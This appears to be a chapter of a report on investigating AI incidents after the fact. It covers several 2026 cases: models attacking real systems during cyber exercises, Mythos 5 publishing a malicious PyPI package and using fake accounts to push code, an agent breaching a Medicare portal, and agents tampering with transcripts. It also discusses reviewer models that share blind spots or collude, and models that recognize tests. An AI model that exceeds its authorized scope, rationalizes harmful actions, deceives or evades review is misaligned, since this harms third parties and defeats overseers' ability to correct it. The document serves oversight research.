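Researchers can test competing explanations for a system's behavior by working out what each one predicts and checking those predictions. They did this when investigating why Kimi K2 Thinking had bypassed a code check in 13% of runs. Kimi's reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

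| Possible explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi wanted to avoid the work | It bypasses the check less often when there are fewer errors | The rate fell smoothly |
| Kimi thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone | Asked in the third person what ought to be done, it sometimes says to leave them | It never did |
| Kimi knew the user would object | After a bypass, it more often chooses a narrow review that would miss what it did | It did not |

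The researchers concluded that Kimi really was lazy, but they found no substantial evidence that it was misaligned. They are less sure of the second conclusion because Kimi might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of reviews, or been willing to cut a corner but not to hide it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* advises investigators to give failed predictions little weight unless they have good reason to think the test would have worked on a misaligned model.

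### A verdict that changed

Anthropic changed its judgment of its own incidents within six weeks. On July 30, 2026, it described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The instructions had said that Claude had no internet access, so Claude had "arguably reasonably" taken the real systems it found for part of the exercise. Security exercises often include realistic details, so realism was not clear evidence that a target was real. Anthropic also saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. It was somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack after recognizing that its target was real.

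Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, was much more critical of the models. It found that they showed *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence selectively to justify their actions, and *recklessness*, trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also regretted making such strong claims in July "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The first analysis was limited because Anthropic had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

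The new analysis also changed which model looked worst. In July, Anthropic had singled out Opus 4.7 as the only model that kept attacking after learning its target was probably real. By September, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had published a malicious package on PyPI.

For the September assessment, Anthropic read the models' reasoning, asked them follow-up questions, reran them on edited transcripts, and examined their internal activity.

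### Reading the reasoning

Mythos 5's run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. At action 81, it wrote that PyPI's defenses against bots looked like those of the real internet. At the next action, it noted that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and "not okay", then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year.

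To test whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the preceding conversation. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly labeled new evidence as real only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. It treated the results as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and did not address whether they were real in the other 27%.

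The comparison shows that the context changed how Mythos 5 read the evidence, but doesn't by itself show that its reading was unreasonable. The fresh copies didn't have the original instructions, which said there was no internet access, and a good simulation would also produce many results that look real.

Mythos 5's next actions are harder to excuse. It planned to look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which is unlikely to be part of such an exercise, yet it never systematically tested whether the internet was real. In five places, it responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way. Anthropic points out that it made none of these remarks while considering a harmful action.

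Reading the chain of thought was Anthropic's main method. Its limitation is that models don't always write down everything they are thinking.

### Asking the model

Anthropic cut off the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems.

Around action 70, shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real internet. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, even though the evidence that the internet was real had kept growing. The share rose again, to about 40%, after the harness condensed the conversation into a summary for the second time, which suggests that the model's belief depended partly on the text that had built up during the run.

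The answers also depended on who Mythos 5 thought would read them. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not see, admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when talking to people, though it says the effect is not large. The wording of the note may account for some of the increase, because this method is known to be sensitive to phrasing. For example, "What's going on?" often got a different answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

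When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. It received no new evidence between the two answers, so they can't both be honest reports of what it believed.

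### Changing the evidence and rerunning

Resampling can show whether a model's stated belief affects what it does. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to the upload, and from an earlier point when it was still exploring, and varied the evidence about whether the internet was real. In separate experiments, Anthropic inserted a reminder shortly before harmful actions about which systems the task covered.

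| Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger signs of a real system, just before the commitment | Mythos 5 said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but went outside its test environment about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of reruns |
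| A reminder of the task's scope as the latest message | It stopped immediately in 90% of reruns |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of reruns |

Stronger evidence therefore changed what Mythos 5 said without clearly changing its actions. The unambiguous statement did stop the original plan, however, so the model was not always indifferent to reality.

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a few turns of the model's own activity are enough to override an instruction. It saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. Momentum could explain much of the behavior without assuming that Mythos 5 secretly knew the truth.

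The method's main limits are that the edits and simulated tool results can't perfectly reproduce the original conditions, and that a rerun starts partway through, so the model may misbehave partly because the transcript already contains misbehavior. Anthropic also relied on other models to classify most of the outputs, so it trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

### Similar attacks with different causes

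Resampling also weakened one of July's reassuring findings, that the internal research model had stopped after recognizing a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from the point of recognition, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

How lucky depends on whether the model's later decisions are independent of one another. If it had a separate 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, the chance that it would stop within 100 actions would be

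1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%

If a model that continues once tends to continue every time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Unlike Mythos 5, the internal model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before reaching the wrong answer, and it always conceded at least some bias when Anthropic questioned it afterwards. Part of its problem was that it had no clear way to quit. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone down.

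Opus 4.7, by contrast, said 89% of the time when asked that its target was a real company, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the system. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, as the model still acted against it in about two-thirds of reruns. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and the remaining actions were mostly harmless browsing and other read-only requests. An explicit prohibition in a message from the operator cut the rate to zero.

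A reviewer who knew only that each model had broken into a real system might recommend the same fix for all three. Clearer information about permission would have helped a lot with Opus 4.7, and a working exit would have helped with the internal model. Even good evidence that the target was real was not enough to stop Mythos 5.

### Looking inside the model

Anthropic used two tools to compare what the models wrote with their activations. A *natural language autoencoder* turns activations into a paragraph describing what they seem to represent. The *template lens* measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

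Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The template lens showed signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of the positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text.

Anthropic also applied the autoencoder to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. For 103 of them (4%), the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalization, for example "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the descriptions may just reflect that text.

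Autoencoders can also produce false output, and the template lens only scores one word at a time. Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own, though they weakly suggest that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express. Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is awkward because those are the two methods that rely on the model to report its reasons honestly.

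Mythos 5's attack is hard to classify as either a mistake or knowing misconduct. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning, but doubts that its stated confidence was entirely genuine. Anthropic still calls the behavior misaligned, because the model reasoned toward the conclusion that let it continue. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the word more narrowly, requiring the system to know that it is violating the user's intent.

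### The UK institute's incident

Mythos 5 also attacked real people in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately turned on internet access and that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The code was not accepted. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

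Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 had in its context just before it submitted the code, and inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They then either questioned the model or let it continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

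With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs.

This is worse than the September result, in which one unambiguous line stopped the original plan every time. The experiments differ in several ways that might explain this. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result, before Mythos 5 had committed to the upload. The institute put its statements in a long summary, when the model was about to submit the code. Anthropic also found that reminders quickly lose their effect, which suggests that placement matters.

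Järviniemi and colleagues also provide better evidence of biased reasoning than the comparison with fresh copies. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas carelessness should produce some errors in the other direction. For example, Mythos 5 cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, though many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 also made the invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to be the reason. However, the researchers knew the right answer when they drew up the list, which may have made bad arguments for the wrong answer easier to notice.

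The institute then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it didn't, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, which suggests that it would have attacked more often if attacking had been easier. Claude Opus 5 attempted the attack in 1% of runs. When it held back, it mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

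The later Claude models Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 almost never attacked, but they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the scenario was a test of their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the later models are better behaved or just better at recognizing tests. Anthropic and the institute disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

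### What the second look required

Deeper analysis of a preserved record can overturn a quick reading of it, but in this case the transcript alone would not have been enough. An investigator with only the text could have found that the model dismissed the evidence and did not test whether the internet was real. The other three methods required access to the model, which the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did not have.

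Explaining how a model came to behave as it did can require a copy saved during training, not just the finished model. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it had left some exercises out of the final version's training, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It trained another version with more of these exercises, starting from a copy saved midway through training. That version averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake that probably contributed to the problem.

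These cases are weaker evidence for waiting years to review a decision. Anthropic changed its verdict after six weeks of additional work, mostly with methods that already existed in July. Interpretability, the method with perhaps the most room to improve, contributed the least.

Waiting may still make resampling more reliable. A model that recognizes a reconstruction as a simulation may not behave as it did in the original run. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main reconstruction of the incident because it was too aware of being in a simulation. In 89% of runs in their broader test, it stated that its tool results were fabricated. Investigators can keep making their simulations more realistic, and a preserved model won't get any better at spotting them.

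## Choosing reviewers and checking their work

A reviewer has to be able to follow the record it is judging. In the Hugging Face case this was hard even for experts, because the agents wrote in fragments full of names that only they used. Small, old models are the easiest to trust, but they would probably be unable to follow such a record. The models most likely to understand it often have similar training to the model that produced it, and perhaps the same faults.

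A reviewer that shares a fault with the model it checks may miss misconduct without meaning to deceive anyone, because it finds the same bad argument convincing. Anthropic found that one of its offline monitors, which read transcripts after a run, would have missed an incident because it accepted the model's own account. A reviewer might also recognize misconduct and cover it up, and in both cases the developer gets a report that shows no problem.

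A capable model can search the record and cite the passages that look bad, and people or a weaker trusted model can then check each one. This works fairly well for accusations, but it helps much less when the capable model reports no problems, because nobody can check a passage it didn't cite.

### Auditing one generation with the next

If a developer eventually builds a model it has good reason to trust, that model can review its predecessor's logs, which live monitoring does not allow. Each new trusted generation can do the same for the one before. The newer model should find the older one's work easier to follow, and the older model had no chance to study its future auditor and learn what would fool it.

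The developer may be wrong to trust the newer model if the older one wrote some of its training data or helped run its safety tests, because the older model could have passed on its own faults or hidden them. METR did not investigate whether HPIM, the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, would eventually have influenced OpenAI's products in this indirect way.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an old model sabotaged its work. An honest auditor would catch sabotage 80% of the time and would never raise a false alarm. If that auditor reports nothing, the chance of sabotage falls to

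0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

Now suppose that a model willing to sabotage its work would also have had a 50% chance of corrupting the auditor, and that a corrupted auditor always reports nothing. A guilty model would then get a clean report 60% of the time instead of 20%, and the chance of sabotage would fall only to

0.1 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9) ≈ 6%

Even if a third generation vouches for the second, someone still has to establish that the first auditor in the chain was trustworthy. Each handover also adds risk. If every generation had a 95% chance of inheriting its predecessor's trustworthiness, and developers had no other evidence, the chance that all ten of ten handovers preserved it would be about 60%.

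Developers can end this regress only with evidence that doesn't depend on an earlier model's judgment. They could test the auditor on cases whose answers people already know, examine its internal activity, or train it without help from the model it will audit. None of these methods is conclusive today. But collecting new evidence for each generation lets a developer recover after wrongly trusting one model, which it couldn't do if it relied on that model to approve the next.

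Even an auditor of doubtful reliability is worth running, since people can check any incriminating evidence it finds. But if it finds nothing, that does not prove the AI under review did nothing wrong.

### How AI analyzed the Hugging Face transcripts

The three reviewers in the Hugging Face investigation couldn't wait for a trusted model. They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would have needed about 65 years to read them all.

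The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, often organized in large trees where agents managed other agents. OpenAI supplied the API credits free, and METR estimates that the team used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also raised the team's rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and picked out a few passages for the investigators to read themselves.

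The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to review the evidence, which created a conflict of interest because the model had run about 5% of the agents involved in the incident.

Some of the problems were plain errors. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early draft of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for falsified tool calls missed several cases, including some by the agent that founded the message board. METR expects that other errors remain in the analysis.

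The agents' judgment was also too charitable. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one episode, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, falsely describing the change so that it looked harmless. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent look at the episode, and it made the account worse by suggesting that the first one might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

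The bias could also be in the opposite direction. METR worries that the analysis agents exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attack was, which would make the incident look more alarming than it was.

The investigators saw no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They also point out that reading transcripts full of agents helping one another could have made the model more inclined to collude. Better instructions reduced some problems, but METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. METR is less confident in its conclusions than it would be for a simpler incident.

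METR replies that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. Given the amount of text, this is hard to dispute. It justifies using AI, but it is a weaker defense of relying so heavily on one model that had joined the attack. Some findings also depend less on that model than others. A false account of an agent's motives could easily have gone unnoticed, but the message board and the attack on Hugging Face are much less likely to have been invented, because OpenAI had a separate copy of the board and Hugging Face had its own evidence of the intrusion.

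### Who sets the terms of an outside review

Outside reviewers have less reason than a developer's own staff to excuse its models, but they usually depend on the developer for access. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI set the dates under investigation and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to answer. The seventh, which OpenAI had asked for, was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behavior.

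The agreement excluded several questions that METR had said a full investigation should answer. The investigators could not look into whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behavior. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes, and the period after July 13, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

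OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to the company had more than 100 raw quotations from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used HPIM. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

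Critics objected that a review is not independent if the company under review can limit the questions, cut the text and decide whether to invite the reviewers back. Some wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and wanted a law to impose such investigations on companies that refuse them.

In the investigators' defense, METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the free credits. OpenAI let the team in while its own inquiry was still under way. OpenAI had planned only two days on site but invited the investigators back twice, partly to fix gaps they had found in the data. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions in some depth. METR considers the exercise an excellent precedent, and its report describes many of the limits that critics later complained about.

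Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave a more general defense a month later in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell which evaluators are competent. She thinks a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret the incident about as well as she can, though she acknowledges that the team did not publish its prompts or code.

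Publishing evidence protects well against investigators who misread what they were given. But readers still won't see what the company never gave the investigators, or get answers to questions the investigators agreed not to ask.

Anthropic agreed to wider terms for METR's investigation of the Claude incidents. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. These terms are closer to what METR has asked for in general. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behavior.

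Anthropic announced the agreement on September 9, and eight weeks from that date was early November. As of November 23, METR's list of updates included no report on the Claude incidents. But the list also omitted the Hugging Face report, which METR had published, so the investigation may have finished even though no report is listed.

In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what the company thinks evaluators need, including expertise and independence. By its definition, independent evaluators hold no equity in Anthropic and don't depend on it financially or operationally. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides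 what falls within them.

Two reviews that METR published that autumn show how such powers work in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review, and they had access only to the company's internal report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and was based on much deeper access.

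| Outside review | What reviewers could use | The company's power over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident (August) | Transcripts, message-board records and staff interviews | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Some facts about HPIM, and raw quotations beyond the first 30 |
| Anthropic's risk report (October) | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could redact anything or veto publication | Nothing |
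| Research speed at Anthropic (November) | Extensive non-public evidence | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The review with the deepest access lost most of its best evidence to redactions, even though the one with the strictest terms lost nothing. This is understandable, because reviewers with deeper access see more commercial secrets. Anthropic said the November redactions were aimed at information that could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose which important evidence it had to leave out, but readers of that report have to rely on METR's judgment much more than Cotra would like.

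Some critics think better access would not make METR independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' staff. Financial auditors generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR as an organization would probably have to withdraw if its employees who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as the law requires auditors to be.

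More money may help with staffing. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but a bank can't make its examiners leave, because the law gives them the right to be there. Anthropic has promised to propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, by December 15, 2026.

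A good review also requires more than independence. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise in the particular systems they assess, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

### Judging what was knowable at the time

Human reviewers have weaknesses of their own, and knowing how things turned out brings out two of them.

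*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overestimate, once an outcome is known, how predictable it was. In an experiment reported in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who did not know the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning, on average, while those who had learned that the British won put the chance at 57%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew an outcome to answer as if they didn't, and the bias remained.

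*Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the risk was clear from the start. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate a surgeon's decision to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. People rated the decision as better when the patient lived than when the patient died. They knew the 8% figure in both cases, so the result gave them no new information about whether the surgeon had chosen well. People generally thought that outcomes should not count in such judgments, but they let outcomes influence them anyway.

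Both biases would distort a review of AI decisions. Suppose an agent installs 1,000 routine software updates, each with an acceptable 1% chance of causing an outage. About ten will cause one. A reviewer who reads only those ten will find ten apparent mistakes, with warning signs that now look obvious, even though the other 990 updates had the same signs. Penalizing the agent for the ten would teach it to avoid updates, though leaving the software out of date may be more dangerous. The reviewer would also overlook an agent that skipped a required backup if skipping it caused no harm.

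It is therefore fair to judge an agent by what it knew, or could reasonably have found out, when it acted. If only its actual knowledge counted, an agent could excuse any action by not checking. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, almost never tried to test its assumption that it was allowed to attack a real company. Ignorance is a poor excuse when an easy check would have corrected it, and reviewers should expect more checking before actions that could do more harm.

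Investigators can still use outcomes to decide where to look and to see how much harm there is to repair. Outcomes can also be evidence about a decision when the original risk is unknown. If an agent calls its updates safe and 200 out of 1,000 cause outages, its risk estimates were almost certainly wrong, though a single outage would be much weaker evidence.

Standards also change between a decision and its review. For example, a developer might allow its agents to install outside software in January and forbid it in August. A reviewer in December should judge a January installation by the January rule. If that rule was unwise, the fault lies with the people who wrote it. The reviewer can then separately apply the August rule to find installations worth undoing.

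Changed standards can also create false trends. In the Hugging Face investigation, a strict search found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%. If reviewers used the looser definition one year and the strict one the next, tampering would seem to have fallen by more than half without any change in behavior. Comparing two years requires applying the same criteria to both sets of records.

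### Testing the reviewers

Overseers can test a reviewer with planted cases, just as they can test a search. If a reviewer finds 80 of 100 planted cases, it would probably find between about 71% and 87% of all cases like those.

Planted cases are a less reliable test of a reviewer that might be dishonest, because a model that recognizes the test can do well on it and still cover up real misconduct. It helps to use confirmed incidents instead of invented ones, and to change names and other details that would reveal the test. Overseers should also include harmless transcripts that look suspicious, since a reviewer can get perfect recall by flagging every transcript.

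An overseer could test whether a reviewer is too charitable by giving it two copies of the same transcript, one with the agent's justifications and one without, and seeing whether the verdict changes. Or the overseer could say in one copy that the agent came from the reviewer's own model family, and in the other that it came from a competitor. The malicious code change in the Hugging Face case would make a good test item, since two analysis agents have already misjudged it and the investigators know the right answer.

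A shared blind spot can cancel much of the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of real cases. If their misses are independent, they will both miss

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

Now suppose they share a blind spot that covers 10% of cases, such as misconduct with a persuasive excuse. Both miss every case in the blind spot. To reach 20% overall, each must also miss one-ninth of the remaining cases, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. If those other misses are independent, the share that both reviewers miss is

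0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 11%

That is almost three times as many as before. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot barely helps, since even a hundred of them would miss 10%.

The blind spot is also hard to see in the reviewers' results. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some twice and seeing how many of the second catch they had already marked, and overseers could try the same with two reviewers. Suppose there are 1,000 real cases. Each reviewer finds 800, and about 711 of these are cases that both found. The estimate would be

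800 × 800 ÷ 711 ≈ 900

The estimate leaves out exactly the 100 cases in the blind spot, and nothing in the overlap reveals that they exist.

Using models from different developers should reduce shared blind spots but won't remove them. Such models learn from much of the same public text, and Mohl and colleagues found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to miss the same cases when looking for one kind of flaw in AI tests. A developer also may not want to send its internal transcripts to a competitor's model. It could instead run a model with publicly available weights on its own computers. That model might be weaker, but it can still be more useful than another copy of the stronger model if it has different faults.

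Hiding the outcome is the obvious way to protect against both hindsight bias and outcome bias. One reviewer sees the transcript only up to the decision and judges the decision, while another sees everything and works out what happened. This is easier with AI decisions than with human ones, because the transcript preserves most of what the agent could see, and an overseer can cut the transcript off at any step.

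An overseer can test an individual AI reviewer for outcome bias by repeating Baron and Hershey's experiment on it. The overseer attaches a harmless ending to one copy of a transcript and a disastrous ending to another, then gives each to a fresh copy of the reviewer. Any consistent difference between their ratings of the decision is outcome bias. A human reviewer can't forget the first ending before reading the second, so testing people takes two groups.

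Hiding the outcome from reviewers gets harder as an incident becomes well known. The training data of a 2028 model will probably include accounts of the Hugging Face attack, so the model may recognize a transcript from it even without the ending. Changing names and dates would help, but the sequence of events could still identify the case.

People also need to reread some of the records themselves. If they read only the passages that a model selected, they can catch what it misinterpreted but not what it missed. Some of what they read should be drawn at random from a pool that includes transcripts the model cleared. The Hugging Face investigators' random sample of 100 board messages, for example, did not depend on what an analysis agent had picked out.

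Like the graders of a search, these readers should record their own judgments before they see the model's. When a transcript is millions of tokens long, the readers will have to read random stretches, with enough context to understand them, instead of the whole run. This is slow and covers only a tiny share of the archive, but each case they settle adds a known answer for testing the next reviewer.

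## What a late finding can correct

Once reviewers find a bad decision, someone has to work out what can still be corrected. A remedy can apply to the people harmed, the output, the AI system, or the overseers who let the decision through.

| What the remedy acts on | Possible remedies | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The people affected | Notice, repair, compensation | OpenAI told an Australian agency that an AI agent had broken into its data portal |
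| The output | Withdrawal, correction, checking work that relied on it | PyPI removed the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had published |
| The AI system | Retraining, restriction, retirement | Anthropic cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations |
| The overseers | New tests, revised trust in monitors and reviewers | Anthropic began testing models on exercises with no permitted solution |

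Delay weakens some of these remedies more than others. A new test is almost as useful three months late, but a warning about a stolen password may be worthless by then.

### Telling the people affected

The first correction is to notify the people harmed, because they may not know that anything happened. The two organizations that Anthropic reached after its July review had not known. Anthropic sent its notices on July 27, three days after it identified the incidents.

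Australia's government waited much longer to hear from OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from e-mails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

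| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI has documented the breach, after reviewing "billions" of runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 29 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw | 5 |

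A faster search could have shortened only the first 54 days. The other 34 passed after OpenAI knew about the breach. The flaw was still there when the agency checked, so anyone else who found it could have used it.

OpenAI sent its e-mail at 2:42 a.m. to an address for security tips from the public, and staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the e-mail. The prime minister complained about the delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*) and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). A developer could avoid some of this delay by contacting a named official and following up until that person replies.

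The delay in finding the Philadelphia case turned out to be harmless. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, the model filled in a form on a police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, leaving the name and contact fields empty. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

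The police learned of this from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it. The department also called on technology companies to keep their systems from sending false information to the police.

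Without the spam label, the delay could have caused harm. If the tip had reached a detective, the detective would have had nobody to call back, and the police might have spent weeks looking for a suspect because of it. Anthropic's notice would then have been the only way to find out that the witness didn't exist.

A developer can send a notice as soon as it knows what its system did, and explain why later. Anthropic's July report did both at once, and the part Anthropic had to revise in September was its account of the models' motives. Public notice can also harm the organizations involved. Anthropic's October report left out their names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, though Anthropic notified each government agency privately.

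How much a late finding can repair depends on what the system did. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model took passwords and other credentials, reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data, and deleted some records. The company can change its passwords. It can restore the deleted records if it still has a backup from before the attack, though such a backup is less likely to exist as time passes. It can't take back data that someone has already copied.

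Compensation is the obvious remedy for damage that can't be repaired. Anthropic's July report describes working to fix the damage with the two organizations it had reached, but doesn't mention paying them. A fair payment would require knowing what the intrusion cost the victim, including staff time, so the victim's records matter as well as the developer's.

### Withdrawing the output and tracing its effects

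Withdrawing an output stops new people from relying on it but doesn't help those who already have. Mythos 5's malicious package was available for only about an hour before PyPI's own security systems removed it. By then it had run on 15 systems, including one at a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Long after the package was removed, Anthropic gave PyPI's staff the technical details they would need to recognize the attack.

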